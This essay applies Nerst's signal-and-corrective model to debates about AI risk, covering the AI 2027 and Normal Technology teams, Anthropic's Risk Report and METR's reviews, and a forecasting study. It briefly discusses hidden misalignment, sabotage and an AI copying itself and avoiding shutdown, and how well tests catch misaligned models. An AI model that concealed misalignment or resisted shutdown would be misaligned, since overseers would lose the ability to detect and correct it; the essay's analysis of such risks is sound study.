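Nerst's model seems to fit disagreements over AI risk well. Many people both fear and welcome AI, though public arguments often set those who fear it against those who welcome it. In Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI*, a collection of interviews with users of the company's chatbot, Claude, hope and alarm mostly appeared together in the same person. For example, an Israeli lawyer saved time by having AI review contracts but worried about losing the ability to read them alone. People who already use Claude probably like AI more than most, and the interviews don't show which attitude is the signal and which is the corrective.

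Suppose Ruth and Peter sit on a committee that advises a government. Ruth thinks AI could escape human control, because companies keep building more capable systems and nobody has a reliable way to make them do what people want. She grants that most uses are beneficial, and would hate to see hospitals give up software that spots tumors. Peter thinks AI is a useful technology like others, and that people will adopt it gradually, as they did electricity. He grants that it needs safeguards, since companies will sell faulty products and criminals will misuse good ones.

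At a hearing, Ruth and Peter each get one minute. Ruth warns that AI could escape human control. Peter takes her for someone who would let patients go undiagnosed because of a film plot, and answers that AI is a technology like any other. Ruth takes him for someone who would connect AI to the power grid and wait to see what happens. She tells him that AI needs rules, and he tells her that it helps doctors, although both of them already knew both things.

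So far Ruth and Peter's disagreement resembles Anna and Ben's about the office. But their views aren't exact reversals. When Peter concedes that AI needs safeguards, he may be thinking of fraud and wrong diagnoses rather than machines that resist being switched off. The word "could" is also vague. Ruth might mean a chance of one in four, while Peter might accept her sentence and mean one in a thousand. They would then hold different beliefs, and acknowledging each other's signals wouldn't change that.

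### Agreement about the next few years

Two widely read accounts of AI's future came out in April 2025. *AI 2027*, by Daniel Kokotajlo and others, is a scenario in which AI systems take over AI research and soon become far more capable than people. In *AI as Normal Technology*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI to electricity and the internet and expect gradual change. That July, members of both teams spent two days at a workshop looking for strong disagreements about the near future and were surprised to find none.

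Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues (2025), in *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, then listed 11 points on which the two teams agree. Several concern "strong AGI", meaning AI that can do nearly everything at least as well as top humans, including learning new tasks and working on its own. In the essay, which appeared in the magazine Asterisk that November, both teams accept that:

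- AI will be a normal technology until strong AGI exists, but strong AGI within the next decade would not be normal at all
- AI systems could beat experts on most existing benchmarks (standard tests of ability) by 2027 or 2028, yet still fail to book a flight reliably at the end of 2029
- strong AGI probably won't arrive before 2029
- AI will matter at least as much as the internet, and its spread through the economy is generally good
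- nobody has solved alignment, the problem of training AI to act in line with human values, so people should treat every system as possibly misaligned
- current AI shouldn't control critical systems, such as nuclear weapons, by itself
- developers should disclose their safety measures and let independent auditors check them, and governments need experts of their own
- very fast progress in secret would be dangerous

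They still disagree about a good deal:

| Question | *AI 2027* team | Narayanan and Kapoor |
|---|---|---|
| When will strong AGI arrive? | Median estimates of 2030, 2033 and 2035 | Not soon; people will outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least 50 years |
| What do high benchmark scores show? | Some are important evidence of how close AI is to automating AI research | Little about how easily AI can do the real job |
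| What follows if AI automates AI research? | A rapid gain in capabilities | Other bottlenecks, such as a lack of real-world data, could hold progress back |
| How much depends on alignment? | A great deal, since other controls will fail as AI becomes increasingly superhuman | It helps, but so do other ways of controlling AI |

Nerst's model seems to fit this disagreement only partly. Each team's signal is in its title, and each makes a concession to the other. The *AI 2027* team accepts that AI is a normal technology for now, and Narayanan and Kapoor accept that strong AGI within a decade would prove their framework wrong or useless. But the second concession applies only if strong AGI arrives that soon, and the teams disagree about how likely that is.

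Two people can agree about what strong AGI would lead to and still expect very different futures, because they disagree about how likely it is to arrive. Suppose, with invented numbers, that both put the chance of social upheaval at 90% if strong AGI arrives within ten years and 5% if it doesn't. One gives strong AGI a 60% chance of arriving in that time, and the other gives it 2%. The overall chance of upheaval is then 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.05, or 56%, for the first person and 0.02 × 0.9 + 0.98 × 0.05, or about 7%, for the second.

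*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a direct rebuttal by the AI Futures Project, from the *AI 2027* side, also disputes six of Narayanan and Kapoor's theses. Three are claims about how the world works: that advanced AI will spread slowly, that AI progress has strict speed limits, and that control without alignment is enough to contain the risk. The thesis that superintelligence is "somewhere between meaningless and impossible" is partly about definitions. Only the other two, on whether to give speculative risks a low priority and whether to prepare for distant ones, are mainly about what deserves attention, and the answers still depend on how likely the risks are.

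*Why They Disagree*, an INSEAD working paper on AI debates on the Lex Fridman podcast, similarly divides the differences between "doomers" and "boomers" into definitional, factual, causal and moral premises. Nerst's model is most useful for disagreements that remain after people agree on the definitions, facts and causes, but here the two sides haven't agreed on the causes.

Narayanan and Kapoor describe a difficulty much like the one that interests Nerst. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they argue that people committed to one worldview struggle to understand another, and that it is hard to find a middle ground between their view and *AI 2027*. The joint essay suggests that patient work can overcome this lack of understanding. The work involved a workshop, several conversations and a draft by the computer scientist Nicholas Carlini, who acted as a go-between. It did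 not resolve the long-term disagreement.

### Low risk, for different reasons

Two parties can also agree on a conclusion but disagree about why it is true. In its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, Anthropic argues at length that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe by acting on goals their developers never intended. Its reasons are that the models probably have no strong hidden capabilities, that severe undetected misalignment is very unlikely, and that its safeguards would probably stop much of the harm if such misalignment did occur. Anthropic rated the risk as low. A security blogger noted in *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) that the rating had been "very low" six months earlier.

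METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, agreed that the risk was low. But its *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) attributed this mostly to the models' limited capabilities rather than to alignment training or safeguards. The reviewers considered Anthropic's report far from adequate for ruling out misalignment with confidence, and doubted that its methods would detect a higher risk. Their review was fairly brief and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review but did neither.

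This is closer to a disagreement about reasons than to a signal with a corrective. If it were the latter, Anthropic would also believe that the risk is low and that the methods need work, and would differ only in emphasis. The two sides are more like engineers who agree that a bridge will survive the winter, one because the steel is sound and the other because there is hardly any traffic. Because their reasons differ, the engineers will give different advice when a new road brings in trucks.

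The two sides disagree mainly about how likely the tests are to catch a misaligned model. Suppose, with invented figures, that a new model has a 10% chance of being misaligned and passes every test. If the tests catch 90% of misaligned models and never raise a false alarm, the chance that this one is misaligned falls to about 1%. If they catch only 30%, it falls to about 7%. If a misaligned model has only a 1% chance of being able to do catastrophic harm, the risk is tiny on either estimate, at 0.01% or 0.07%. For a more capable model with a 50% chance of being able to do such harm, the risk is 0.5% or 3.6%, and the two sides might no longer both call it low.

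This is therefore a substantive dispute about evidence, and researchers could make progress on it by deliberately training misaligned models and counting how many the tests catch. METR had already raised the issue in a March 2026 review of Anthropic's report on sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, where it disagreed mainly about the sensitivity of the alignment assessment. In May, METR published a review of another Anthropic report, on the risk from models that automate AI research, and found that the report didn't adequately support its conclusion.

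In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, the reviewers again agreed that catastrophic risk was low, but thought it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research. The models had either crossed it or not, so the two sides can't simply be stressing different parts of the truth. But according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), much of the confidential evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organizations were very unsure how to combine it. Outsiders can't check which interpretation is best, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

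Emphasis matters more in how people describe such findings. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, headed his discussion of the October review "METR Questions Risk Report Methodology But Affirms Risk is Low". Reversing the two halves would have made the heading more worrying but just as accurate.

Mowshowitz also reports an exchange that fits Nerst's model better than the METR reviews do. Nathan Calvin, an AI safety advocate, listed nine things Anthropic had done that seemed at odds with its talk of safety. They included deals for $500 billion of computing power and the end of its unilateral commitment to slow down if it couldn't show that its models were safe enough. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, thanked Calvin for constructive and honest criticism and admitted that some of the items were mistakes. He then listed sacrifices Anthropic had made for safety, such as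 supporting a California AI law and adopting strong protections against biological misuse, and said that they far outweighed the items on Calvin's list.

The two men disputed few of the events and mostly disagreed about what they meant overall, much like the two residents and the factory. Amodei opened as Nerst advises, by acknowledging his critic. But his defense also relies on a causal claim, that a company influences the rest of the industry far more if its models are among the best. If that is false, several of his exceptions are no longer justified. Mowshowitz thinks opinions of Anthropic depend on which parts people care about most, which is largely a matter of values, and on what they think would be sufficient. What would actually be sufficient depends on how hard the safety problem is.

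### A gap that survived eight weeks of discussion

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute tried to find out why informed people disagree so strongly about AI risk. It recruited 11 "skeptics", nine of them superforecasters (people with an excellent record of predicting world events), and 11 "concerned" experts. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the study, recommended some of the experts. Over eight weeks, the participants read background material, argued online and on video calls, and made forecasts. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on this and the median concerned participant 31.

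The institute published the results in 2024 as *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. The main question was how likely AI was to cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, which meant human extinction or a collapse from which civilization never recovers. The median estimates barely moved toward each other:

| Group | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Skeptics | 0.10% | 0.12% |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% |

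Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates said they did so because policymakers and the public were paying more attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4, not because the skeptics had persuaded them.

If the two groups had merely been talking past each other, eight weeks should have narrowed the gap more. Each group could summarize the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding explains little of the gap. The strict definition of a catastrophe didn't cause it either. When the researchers asked about the chance that more than 60% of humanity would die within some five-year period before 2100, the groups' medians were 1% and 32%.

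The participants also looked for cruxes, questions with an answer by 2030 that would shift their estimates for 2100. For example, a concerned participant might start at 25% and think a question has a 20% chance of being answered "yes". If a "yes" would lower her estimate to 6.2% and a "no" would raise it to 29.7%, the question is a good crux because either answer would move her. The weighted average, 0.2 × 6.2 + 0.8 × 29.7, is still 25%, since she can't expect in advance to change her mind in a particular direction.

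The question that would most reduce the two groups' disagreement was whether evaluators would find, before 2030, that an AI system could copy itself, obtain resources and avoid being shut down. The researchers named it after ARC Evals, which later became METR. They calculated that learning the answer would narrow the gap between a typical pair from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5 on average, only about 5% of the disagreement. Most of the disagreement must therefore concern events after 2030 or differences in outlook that no short-term forecast captures.

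Those differences in outlook resemble Nerst's signals. The skeptics tended to start from the idea that the world usually changes slowly. The concerned group tended to start from the fact that more intelligent species have often wiped out less intelligent ones, as humans did with many large mammals. The skeptics also had correctives. One called the risk low at first glance but far too high given the stakes, and another identified as "risk concerned" despite being in the skeptical group. The skeptics' median estimate of the chance that AI would cause some severe harm within the next thousand years, including a large fall in population or well-being, was 30%, and the concerned group's was 40%. Much of the dispute was therefore about how soon and how completely things might go wrong.

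The study can't show how most people disagree about AI. It had only 22 participants, and the organizers chose them because they disagreed, while Nerst's model is about people with moderate views. The small change is also not unusual for adversarial collaborations, in which researchers with opposing views work together on a shared question. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* reports that about 34% of the scholars surveyed said such a project had changed beliefs, 24% said it hadn't, and 41% said it was complicated. *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, Risk Analysis, 2025) presents the AI work as an exploration of the method's limits.

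A much larger survey found another disagreement about the future. In *The AI expectations gap*, Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026) asked 10,980 US adults and 1,334 Anthropic employees mostly the same questions. The paper reports that the two groups had similar views of what AI could do in August 2026. But 91% of the employees and only 39% of the public expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030. Over half of the employees expected AI to be able to do at least 80% of their current work by then, compared with 5% of US workers.

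Like the two teams in Asterisk, the two groups did share an "if" statement. In both groups, people who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected higher unemployment, and the link was about equally strong. Sacher and colleagues therefore had little reason to think that the staff and the public held different theories of the labor market. The two groups made different estimates using roughly the same theory. Anthropic's staff see more of its technology but also have reasons to believe in it, so we can't tell from the survey who is right. This disagreement still differs from the one about the zebra, because by the end of 2030 one group's estimates will have turned out closer.

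### Telling emphasis from belief

These cases suggest a test for Ruth and Peter. Each first states the corrective to their own view: Ruth says that most uses of AI are beneficial, and Peter says what he wants safeguards against. Each then gives a probability for the same event by the same date, such as an AI system causing a catastrophe by 2100, and says which specific policies they would support. They then check whether their answers still differ.

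| Probabilities | Policies | What they disagree about |
|---|---|---|
| Similar | Similar | Mostly emphasis |
| Similar | Different | Values, or what the policies would cost and achieve |
| Different | Similar | A belief that doesn't affect this decision |
| Different | Different | A belief that does, and perhaps values as well |

The two *Common Ground* teams mostly belong in the third row for now. They have very different expectations of strong AGI, but both want audits and transparency. One skeptic in the forecasting study similarly argued that a 1% chance of most of humanity dying should lead to the same policy as a 25% chance.

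Whether that is right depends on the policy, as another invented calculation shows. Suppose a catastrophe would do 100 units of harm, and a law requiring safety tests would halve the risk but do 0.1 units of harm itself. Someone who puts the risk at 25% expects the law to prevent 12.5 units of harm, and someone at 1% expects it to prevent 0.5, so both should support it. At 0.12%, the skeptics' final median, it prevents only 0.06 units, which is less than the harm it does. Suppose a long pause in AI development would also halve the risk but do 5 units of harm. The person at 25% should still support it, but the person at 1% should oppose it. These two could work together on the testing law for years and then disagree about a pause, even if each understood the other perfectly.

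Ruth and Peter should therefore ask about several policies, including some that would hurt. They should also ask what they would want if AI became much more capable, since METR and Anthropic agree about current models for reasons that may not hold for later ones. They should treat the numbers with some care, because people find it hard to tell a 0.1% chance from a 1% chance, and anyone who over-leans can exaggerate a probability as easily as a slogan. Peter can check for exaggeration by asking Ruth what evidence would lower her number, and by how much. If she can't think of any, the number may only restate her signal.
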